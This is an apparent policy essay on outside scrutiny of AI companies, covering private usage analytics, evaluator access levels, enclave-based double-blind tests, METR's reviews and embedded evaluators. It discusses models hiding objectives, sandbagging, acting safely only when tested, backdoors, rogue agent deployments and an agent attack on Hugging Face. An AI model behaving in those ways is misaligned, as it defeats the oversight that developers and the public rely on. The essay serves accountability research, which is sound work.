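Even the strongest setting gives a fairly loose guarantee. Its values of ε for clustering, cluster sizes, keyword counts and the keyword list add up to 5, which allows one conversation to make a result about 150 times as likely. At the weakest setting, the total is 17 and the factor is about 24 million. The guarantee covers a single conversation rather than all of a user's conversations. These limits describe the worst case, and real leaks may be much smaller.

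Two results in Urania's favour are weaker than they sound. An AI judge preferred its descriptions to the ordinary ones 62% to 70% of the time, but rated both below 1.4 out of 5 on average. Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would be more likely to notice the missing detail. They also tested whether someone could tell from the descriptions if a dataset contained a particular sensitive conversation. Urania scored 0.53 and the ordinary system 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With 200 runs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

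Annamalai and colleagues provide better evidence from attacks on a version of Urania with ε = 25, a very weak privacy setting. With Claude models, the attacker's confident answers were right 48% of the time, compared with 100% against the copy of Anthropic's tool. At ε = 50 the figure rose to 65%, and with one other family of models it reached 100%. Noise can therefore reduce the damage even when the formal guarantee is weak, but not reliably. Kairouz works at Google and helped create Urania, but Annamalai and colleagues also reported these failures.

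Researchers would also lose some of the comparisons that made the Anthropic pilot useful. *SHIP* (2026), which compares five differentially private methods including Urania, notes that earlier work mostly handles one attribute at a time. Separate counts of long conversations and of high-stakes conversations cannot show whether high-stakes conversations tend to be long.

### Google's provably private analytics

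Urania limits what a result can reveal, but users still have to trust the company to run it as described. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe a Google system that lets outsiders check this. It works as follows:

1. A user's device encrypts the data and attaches a policy listing the programs that may process them.
2. A key service inside a secure enclave gives the decryption key only to those programs.
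3. An AI model, also inside an enclave, reads each upload and sorts it into a category.
4. Another program limits how much each upload can contribute, adds up the categories and adds noise.
5. The analyst sees only the noisy totals.

Google publishes the code and records the approved versions in a public log. Before uploading anything, the device checks that the log includes the key service and the policy. Google has used the system to find out what topics people record in Recorder, a speech transcription app.

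Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* promises that nobody can inspect an individual's data. That promise depends on the chip manufacturers being honest and independent of Google. It also doesn't cover side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long a program takes to run or the length of an encrypted file.

The privacy guarantee holds for any question. Even if an analyst writes a prompt meant to single out one person, the noise limits what the answer can reveal. Researchers with query access could therefore revise their questions, within the privacy budget, without a new privacy review each time. A company would still need to check for other dangers, such as descriptions of how to get around its safeguards.

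The main drawbacks are lower accuracy and less flexibility. The deployed system used a version of Google's Gemma 3 with only 4 billion parameters, which is small for a task such as judging whether a user feels frustrated. The system produces totals for categories but does not write cluster descriptions. Cheu and colleagues plan to support larger models and private clustering.

The guarantee covers one upload, so a person whose phone uploads every day has less protection than someone whose phone uploads once. Google plans to let analysts set the limit for each user over a period such as a week.

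Enclaves would also offer less to chatbot users than to Recorder users, because an AI company usually already has its users' conversations on its own servers. The company could use an enclave to prove that a particular study ran as promised, but this wouldn't stop its staff from reading the same conversations outside the enclave.

### The Imperial College audit

Anthropic's tool has no mathematical guarantee, so the company commissioned a practical test. It gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London's AI Security and Privacy Lab the clusters it planned to publish from the pilot, along with its threat model. The specialists had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with the offer of more, to identify users or break the threat model in some other way.

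The testers did not identify anyone or find a violation. But they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence, because the cluster's description contained phrases distinctive to the software. They could not link the software's use to a particular person, small group or organisation, so Anthropic did not count this as a violation or remove the cluster.

Anthropic still plans to raise the minimum number of users and to change how Claude writes descriptions so that they copy fewer distinctive phrases. It also plans to try the testers' method on future datasets before releasing them. These changes address a weakness, since a phrase from a company's private software could be much more revealing than one from a public project.

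The audit is good evidence that a skilled stranger could not easily identify people from this release. The testers' success with the software strengthens this evidence, because it shows they could find connections Anthropic's own reviewers had missed. But they examined only results that had already passed human review, and they had no private knowledge of the users. They also worked only from the finished data, so they did not test the attack with fake conversations. Annamalai and colleagues make this last criticism, and argue that audits should assume stronger attackers than those that seem most likely today.

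A failed attack also doesn't show how often a better one would succeed, and the audit gives no estimate. Anthropic could make one by adding conversations from invented people to a sample and asking testers to discover those people's secrets. If the testers failed with all 60 invented people, for example, the success rate for similar cases would probably be below 5%.

Its result may also become outdated. The EDPB recommends rechecking anonymised data from time to time, because attackers gain new methods and information. Anthropic can raise its threshold for the next study, but it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

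### Whether users agreed

Even perfect anonymity does not mean that users have consented to the research. Someone who asks Claude for advice about a divorce may not want a university to study how they felt during the conversation, or to use their words at all, even if nobody can identify them.

*How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that Anthropic may share "aggregate, privacy-preserving insights" with outside audiences. A user who finds this page would not learn from it that outsiders may also choose the questions. METR's sample was the only one that Anthropic says it limited to people who had agreed to model training, which is different from agreeing to take part in a study.

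Anthropic also runs research in which people knowingly take part. Its Interviewer tool asks users questions directly, and Anthropic explains how it collects and uses their answers. Nobody invited the people in the pilot's samples to take part this way.

One reply is that the pilot barely changed what happened to users. Anthropic already uses the same tool to analyse conversations, and the outside researchers saw no more of them than Anthropic's own researchers do. This is a good answer to the fear that outsiders read private messages, but it doesn't address the concern of someone who would accept a company studying its own product and still object to a university studying their emotions.

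EU privacy law does not restrict the use of anonymous results, because they are not personal data, but it does apply when a company processes personal data to produce them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says that the company needs a legal basis for this processing and should tell people clearly that it will happen. The EU's highest court has also ruled that when an organisation collects personal data from people, it must tell them who will receive the data, even if the recipient cannot identify anyone. This ruling would matter most if a company shared results that were anonymous to the researcher but not to the company.

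The most persuasive reply is that society needs the research. Anthropic argues that real oversight requires outsiders to ask their own questions. Asking everyone for permission first would also skew the sample, as it can with data donation. This argument is stronger for a study of whether chatbots harm vulnerable users than for a study that only satisfies curiosity.

Letting people opt out would respect most objections with little harm to the research. Suppose 5% of users opted out and brought high-stakes tasks to Claude twice as often as everyone else. If researchers measured a rate of 12% among the remaining users, the rate for all users would be 12.6%. The error would be larger for topics that people especially want to keep private, because the people who opted out might include many of those the researchers wanted to study.

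Users also need to know what they are opting out of. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi et al., 2026) proposes a log where people could inspect every disclosure of their data, but the design does not cover results that combine many users. A public list of studies, like the one OpenSAFELY keeps for research on health records, would be simpler. Anthropic could publish each study's topic before it begins and withhold the exact questions and dates until afterwards, so that nobody could use them to plan an attack.

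## How much access a model test needs

Testing a model avoids most of these privacy problems because the evaluator can write the prompts instead of studying what users wrote. How much access to the model the evaluator needs depends on the claim being tested. Sufficient access is the least access that would let the evaluator confirm or refute that claim.

### Three claims about a model

Suppose a company claims that its model refuses to help people build weapons. Anyone who can send prompts might refute this by getting the model to help once. Confirming the claim is harder. If 3,000 randomly chosen questions about weapons all produce refusals, the failure rate on similar questions is probably below 0.1%, but the rate could be higher for attackers, who choose their wording to avoid a refusal.

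The evaluator also needs to know what caused the refusals. Many companies run separate filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests and answers. An evaluator who can switch these off can test whether the model itself would refuse, which matters if attackers might get past the filters.

A company might instead claim that its model lacks a dangerous capability, such as carrying out a cyberattack. Again, one success refutes the claim, but a failure doesn't prove it, because the model may have refused or underperformed on purpose, or the evaluator may have prompted it badly. Testing a "helpful-only" version, which the company has not trained to refuse, largely rules out refusal. Reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, can help detect the other two problems. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples, can bring out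 abilities that prompting misses.

The hardest claim to confirm is that a model has no hidden objective, since a model with one might behave well whenever it appears to be under test. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a team with a model's training data and weights (the numbers that make up the model) found a hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. This suggests that deep access helps, but the successful team had both the weights and the data, so the comparison can't show which it needed. Finding nothing would also prove much less than finding a hidden objective.

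### Charnock's access levels

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits the companies that sign it to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access. This can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", but the Code does not list what each includes. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to supply that detail in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They separately consider access to the model, information about it and time for testing, then combine these into three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

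| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Wording in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with chain of thought, helpful-only versions and the ability to switch off classifiers | System prompt, risky topics in the training data, how well safeguards perform | At least 20 working days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box, with fine-tuning and the probabilities behind outputs | Detailed methods of the company's own tests | At least 20 working days | "State of the art" |
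| AL3 | White-box | Full internal test reports, detailed contents of the training data | More than 20 working days | "More innovative" |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the result. AL1 gives an evaluator most of what they need to test refusals. AL2 adds fine-tuning, which a capability test may need. A search for hidden objectives probably requires AL3.

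Even AL1 is more access than many evaluators have received. External evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Their evidence for AL2 comes from separate cases, such as one company allowing fine-tuning and another sharing details of its classifiers, so it doesn't show that any evaluator has had everything AL2 includes.

The Code explicitly calls for versions with the fewest safeguards when outsiders monitor a model after release. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should get them before release too. That seems sensible, since a test before release can still affect the decision to release, but a company could read the Code more narrowly.

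### Levels of assurance

Access levels describe what an evaluator receives. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The audits it describes cover a company's decisions, computing hardware and security as well as its models.

| Level | Typical access | Duration | Estimated cost | What it could miss |
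|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Black-box access to several versions, some internal documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that are hard to bring out, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box access, samples of logs, interviews across the company | Months | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment |
| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
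| AAL-4 | Surprise inspections, checks on hardware, several independent teams | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if investment began soon. They describe the costs as very uncertain. Many of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they could benefit from demand for audits.

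The scheme's most useful requirement is to state what an audit could have missed. A typical AAL-1 conclusion is "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". An AAL-1 auditor has had a few weeks and has taken most of the company's statements on trust, so this conclusion doesn't establish that the system can't assist with them, though a reader could easily take it that way.

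The two sets of levels don't match. AAL-1 includes logits, the raw scores used to pick a model's next word, but Charnock and colleagues classify logits as grey-box access and leave them out of AL1. A contract should therefore list the tools and documents the evaluator will receive instead of just naming a level.

### Trading access for data and computing power

Charnock and colleagues argue that one kind of access can't generally replace another. For example, a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when given a secret trigger, is very hard to find by prompting, even with the full training data. But they accept that deeper access can partly make up for a short test.

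In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues measured such trade-offs directly. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job, and varied how much of the target model each probe could see, how many queries it could learn from, and the probe's size, as a measure of computing power. They ran each combination 64 times on three tasks.

To measure unfairness, the researchers built 1,650 small yes-or-no classifiers and used probes to estimate the gap between each classifier's average predictions for two groups. Averages of 0.60 and 0.45, for example, would give a gap of 0.15. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for medium and large probes, and using a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor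 can estimate it by collecting more of them.

In one task, probes had to detect a dishonest developer that sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers scored the probes on how well they separated honest from manipulated responses, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes that saw only the yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50 however many queries they had, because a false answer looked just like a real one. On average, the raw score behind each answer added 0.08, the internal layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05.

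The researchers tested lie detection on four publicly downloadable language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used transcripts in which the models had been told either to be truthful or to deceive, and scored the probes in the same way.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Outputs and one internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

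Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. If a company refuses an auditor any internal access, the auditor could therefore recover most of the loss by collecting 30 times as many transcripts. The value of access also varied by model. Using only the reply text, probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, so a rule based on tests of one model may require too much or too little access to another.

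The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one setting, where models' answers differed from those they gave under neutral conditions, the probes for two models did no better than chance. More training data often made the probes slightly worse on new kinds of lies, probably because they had learned details specific to the old ones.

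An auditor looking for a hidden objective has no labelled examples of the behaviour, so the 0.67 is a better guide than the 0.99. White-box access gives the auditor more to examine, but they still need a method that works on deception nobody has seen before.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and computing power can sometimes replace one another. Their results support this for fairness and partly for lies, but support Charnock and colleagues on manipulation. Their estimates of how much of one resource replaces another are less reliable. The charts of these trade-offs use the best of 64 runs, chosen on the test data, but a real auditor would not know which run was best. For the first two tasks, the probes were also trained on more than 1,000 similar models with known answers, which nobody auditing a single commercial model would have. The study did not test access to weights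 or training data, advantages that the successful team had in the hidden-objective experiment.

### Why evaluators also keep secrets

Evaluators, like companies, have secrets to protect. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) treats the secrecy of the test as particularly important because a developer who knew the tasks could train a model to hide its abilities on them, or to behave safely only on them.

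Leaks can also happen by accident, because an evaluator who tests a model through an API sends every prompt to the developer's computers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models it examined. Developers can promise not to log an evaluator's prompts, but the evaluator can't check whether they keep that promise.

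In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue that a good test must protect the privacy of both the developer and the evaluator, and that existing methods are especially poor at protecting the evaluator. An API protects the model but exposes the test to the developer, while giving the evaluator a copy of the weights does the reverse.

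### Running a test in a secure enclave

A secure enclave can protect both, because even the computer's owner should not be able to read what is inside. Trask and colleagues describe a test that uses PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the prompts and any code for analysing the answers.
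2. One of them rents a computer with an enclave and starts it. This gives that side the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privileges.
3. Both sides ask the enclave for a signed fingerprint of its software and check it against the version they expect. The signature relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or the test to practise on.
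5. Each side uploads its real code and data in encrypted form.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can hide sensitive parts, as long as the hidden code uses only functions from an approved list that cannot send data out.
7. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.

OpenMined first tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the trial. It used GPT-2, an openly available model, as a stand-in for Anthropic's own, and a five-row sample of a public biology dataset as the test, so neither side had a real secret at stake.

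Google went further in a pilot that *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are private, with prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. The prompts came from a reserve set belonging to MLCommons, which runs the AILuminate safety benchmark, and no model had processed them before. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the answers, and its own staff judged them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with private prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

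In a pilot test of Gemini, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The technical report gives no test scores, so the pilot is evidence about the method, not Gemini's safety. Trask and colleagues, who include staff from Google, OpenMined and AVERI, report a computing overhead of less than 5%. Legal agreements and code review took more effort.

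#### What the enclave leaves unprotected

The pilot did not fully carry out step 6. Google's model relied on private code that would have been too hard to replace, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of the code or confirm that the code used only approved functions.

A larger weakness is that the evaluators still had to trust Google. As with Google's analytics system, the protection depends on the chip manufacturer being independent of the cloud provider. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the developer whose model was being tested. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what software was running, and outsiders could not fully rebuild parts of that software to check it. Nothing suggests that Google cheated, but an evaluator who suspected a developer of cheating would want a different company to run the cloud and verify the software.

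The procedure also doesn't prove that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a partial remedy, in which an enclave posts signed results to a public registry so that users can check whether the model they are using passed.

A model may still recognise a test and change its behaviour even when the prompts are hidden from its developer. A developer that knows the topics can also train a model on questions similar to the secret ones. The pilot used a small model on a single graphics processor, while the largest models would need many enclaves working together.

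Keeping a test secret does not give it more access to the model. AVERI judged answers to prompts, which is black-box testing. An enclave could in principle run code that examines a model's internals without showing them to the evaluator, but the developer would have to approve that code.

OpenMined has also used PySyft for something closer to query access, as *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* reports a demonstration on a non-public training dataset held by EleutherAI, an AI research group. Such access could help with claims about hidden objectives, since training data may contain important clues. But the dataset's owner learns the question, so this approach protects the evaluator less than the Google pilot did.

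### The security risks of outside access

With Google's support, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts about what could go wrong when outsiders test a private model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. The table shows some of the ratings.

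| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting round safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts | Medium | None listed | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | None listed | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Seeing training data | None listed | Medium | Low | High |

Hurel and colleagues also warn about stolen passwords and about access that stays open after a test ends. They conclude that every type of access carries some risk, and consider the ability to change a model the most dangerous.

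The ratings are expert judgements, not measured rates, and the incidents behind them provide little evidence about evaluators because most involve customers, criminals, contractors or a company's own staff. The clearest case involving outside researchers dates from February 2023, when Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full model ended up on a file-sharing network. That is a good reason not to hand out copies of weights, but a weak argument against letting evaluators work through an API or on the company's premises, since the company keeps the weights in both cases.

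Some risks remain even then. Researchers have used the probabilities behind a model's outputs to work out details of its architecture. But any paying customer can already send prompts, which has a "high" rating for getting round safeguards. The relevant risk is the additional risk from giving an evaluator more access than customers have.

The proposed safeguards, mostly familiar from computer security, include vetting evaluators, limiting their access to what a test requires, logging their sessions, and making their accounts expire automatically. Hurel and colleagues also recommend enclaves for access to weights and an isolated environment for fine-tuning. Isolation removes much of the danger of changing a model, because an evaluator who alters a temporary copy cannot affect the version customers use.

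Hurel and colleagues want developers to review evaluators' query patterns for signs that someone is copying the model, but a developer who reads the queries learns the contents of a test that is meant to stay secret. An intermediary could do the review instead, or software in the enclave could check for copying and report only suspicious activity.

### The cost of a shallow test

A shallow test does harm when it leads a company to release a dangerous model. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability, and a black-box test would detect it half the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the capability falls only to about 11%. With a deeper test that detects it 90% of the time, the chance would fall to about 2%. This example uses invented numbers and assumes that neither test raises false alarms, but it shows that a clean result is weak evidence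 when a test often misses the capability.

Nobody has good estimates of the real detection rates. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson complained in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (2024) that evidence on the benefits and risks of different types of access was generally lacking. Goyal and colleagues have since supplied some evidence on the benefits, but there is still very little on how often evaluators cause leaks.

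The case for deeper access is strongest in tests for dangerous capabilities. Helpful-only versions and fine-tuning address known reasons a test might miss an ability, and the developer can provide both without the weights leaving its computers. Charnock and colleagues similarly call AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. Companies may still prefer shallower tests because a leak would hurt them most, while much of the harm from a missed capability would fall on other people.

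For an ordinary fairness audit, a larger allowance of queries may be more useful than access to the model's internals (white-box access), and it exposes fewer secrets. White-box access is harder to justify on the evidence so far when testing for hidden objectives, even though black-box access is clearly inadequate for that purpose. White-box methods are unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of deception, but evaluators can hardly improve them for the most capable models without access to those models.

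## METR's reviews and embedded evaluators

Testing a model from outside reveals little about how its developer uses it, monitors it or decides when to release it. That evidence is in internal records and in what staff know. METR, the non-profit that studied Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's pilot, has obtained such evidence under three kinds of arrangement, which differ in who frames the question and who looks for the evidence.

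| Arrangement | Who frames the question | Who finds the evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a company's report | Company | Company, which also answers the reviewer's questions | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025 |
| Joint exercise | METR | Companies supply information, and METR tests their models | Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 |
| Embedding | Evaluator, within an agreed scope | Evaluator | METR's work inside Anthropic since October 2026 |

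Query access is a different mix, in which the outsider frames the question and the company produces the answer.

### Reviews of Anthropic's own reports

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, posed a very low risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help bring about a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR checked the argument:

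1. Anthropic sent METR drafts of the report with and without the confidential passages. It also sent a draft review by one of its own teams, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind an earlier internal ruling on what Opus 4 could do.
2. METR asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist", a questionnaire about assumptions on which METR expected its verdict to depend.
3. METR followed up in writing and in calls with staff. It asked, for example, how much more computing had gone into one model than another, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.
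4. METR graded 16 claims on their evidence and reasoning, and stated whether it agreed with each.
5. Anthropic revised its report and METR revised its review, several times over.

METR agreed with 14 of the claims and mostly agreed with the other two. Anthropic had chosen the scope of its report, which covered nine ways a model might commit sabotage, from planting hidden flaws in code to interfering with government decisions. METR judged Anthropic's argument on each.

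An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones. The published version lists 9 and 3, some of them new, and METR says that Anthropic's final report addressed many of the earlier complaints. As a result, the public got a better-argued report but can't see what most of the original problems were.

METR changed its practice in 2026, when it published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the version dated 11 February and one of the revised version dated 3 March. It recommended the first review to readers. In May it did the same for a section of Anthropic's February risk report.

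METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all three reviews but each time found the evidence weaker than Anthropic did. In March it thought several supporting claims needed more analysis. Its confidence was also based partly on the fact that people had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

The May review concerned the risk that AI could automate research and development. METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used internally. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests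 of the model.

A careful reviewer can catch mistakes without working inside the company, and can object to the question the company asked as well as its answer. METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself. But METR could not collect the missing evidence, and in both 2026 reviews it relied on what had happened since the model's release, which is evidence that comes too late to influence the decision to release.

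A reviewer also has to know what to ask, which was a problem for the academics in Meta's 2020 election project. METR partly addresses this with a checklist that requires the company to take a definite position on the most important assumptions. But METR could not publish Anthropic's answers, so nobody else can hold the company to them.

METR still does reviews like these. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication.

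### The Frontier Risk Report

In a pilot that began in February 2026, METR set the question itself. It wanted to know whether the AI agents that leading companies used internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covers the month from 16 February to 16 March. The process went like this:

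1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought.
2. Each company also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was moving.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company approved the non-public information that METR could disclose.
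5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment on it but had no right to approve it.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly resistant to the companies' countermeasures.

This gave METR more freedom than a review did. It could test the companies' best models itself and write about the whole industry without asking permission. Because it assessed companies instead of particular models, it could repeat the exercise without waiting for a release, and it tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

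#### The option to leave silently

Any company could withdraw, for any reason, until it had approved the release of its information, and METR would not announce the departure. A company could therefore leave because it disliked METR's private report, and the public would not find out.

All four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth dropped out. Dropouts could make the industry look safer than it is. For example, if 20% of companies had a serious problem and half of those left while every other company stayed, only about 11% of the companies in the published report would have a serious problem.

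The option probably also helped persuade four competitors to join a process that had no established template. If so, the report might otherwise have covered fewer companies or not been written at all.

#### METR's account of the pressure it was under

METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way. By its own account, METR:

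- offered companies the silent exit
- set a relatively high bar for contesting their redactions
- left out an unflattering claim in some cases, when it considered the claim neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment
- tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety

METR nevertheless stands by its conclusions. It called the pilot an excellent step towards a repeatable method, but acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

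That defence is fairly convincing for the main conclusion, which was unflattering and covered the industry as a whole. It is less reassuring to a regulator who wants to know which company has the weakest safeguards, since METR deliberately avoided comparisons. Dropping a weak claim is good practice only if the evaluator is equally strict with claims that favour the company. If it is stricter with criticism, the report will be biased towards the company even if every sentence in it is true.

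A commenter on METR's summary blamed the voluntary arrangement: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This was probably true in the spring, but by September companies had stronger reasons to want outsiders to vouch for them.

### The September 2026 pledges

Over the summer, details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, the dataset-sharing site. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the news alarmed people in the field and that worries about catastrophic risks drew public attention.

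In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), then argued that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. The essay also proposed that every leading company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic promised to grant this access immediately, whatever its rivals did. In *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, Nolan (2026) reported the promise on 12 September. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same level of access that day.

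Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Read literally, this is a much weaker promise, because a company could keep it by having one evaluator test one model from outside.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, explained why that would not be enough. It pointed out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may also come from a company's internal use of a model, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo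 was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion. But its point about timing still holds, since a test just before release can't prevent an accident earlier in development.

#### The open letter

On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, set out what they would consider a credible arrangement. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

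- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control. AI companies don't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them for particular findings.
- **Several viewpoints.** Each company embeds multiple organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another and with staff.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject to limited redactions, and can speak directly to the company's board.
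- **Protection from retaliation.** A company can't punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions with lawsuits, and their funding doesn't depend on pleasing it.
- **Access.** Evaluators see what highly privileged employees doing similar work can see, and can speak to staff candidly and one to one.

The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes the forum as a coalition of watchdog groups that includes METR. Some signatories therefore stood to gain from the work they were asking companies to provide. But the conditions are demanding for evaluators too, since one that sells other services to an AI company might have to give up those contracts.

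The letter exempts sensitive data about customers and other third parties from full access. An embedded evaluator could see how a company trains and monitors its models but still be unable to read users' conversations, so query access would remain useful for studying those conversations. The signatories said that embedding should add to wider access for independent researchers, not replace it.

Three days later, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommended continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear way to escalate disputes. It suggested starting with how companies monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned.

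### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and workspace. Сизов's Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that their access to internal tools roughly matches that of the company's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

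These terms address the main weakness of a review. Someone with a company laptop can find a document they would not have known to request, and a conversation with an engineer can reveal what the official account leaves out. METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto these assessments but can redact certain kinds of information. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in a high-access assessment published on 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

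Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

### Four evaluators inside OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments, under agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside them. The table compares the five arrangements.

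| Evaluator and host | People | Duration | What the evaluator can see | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
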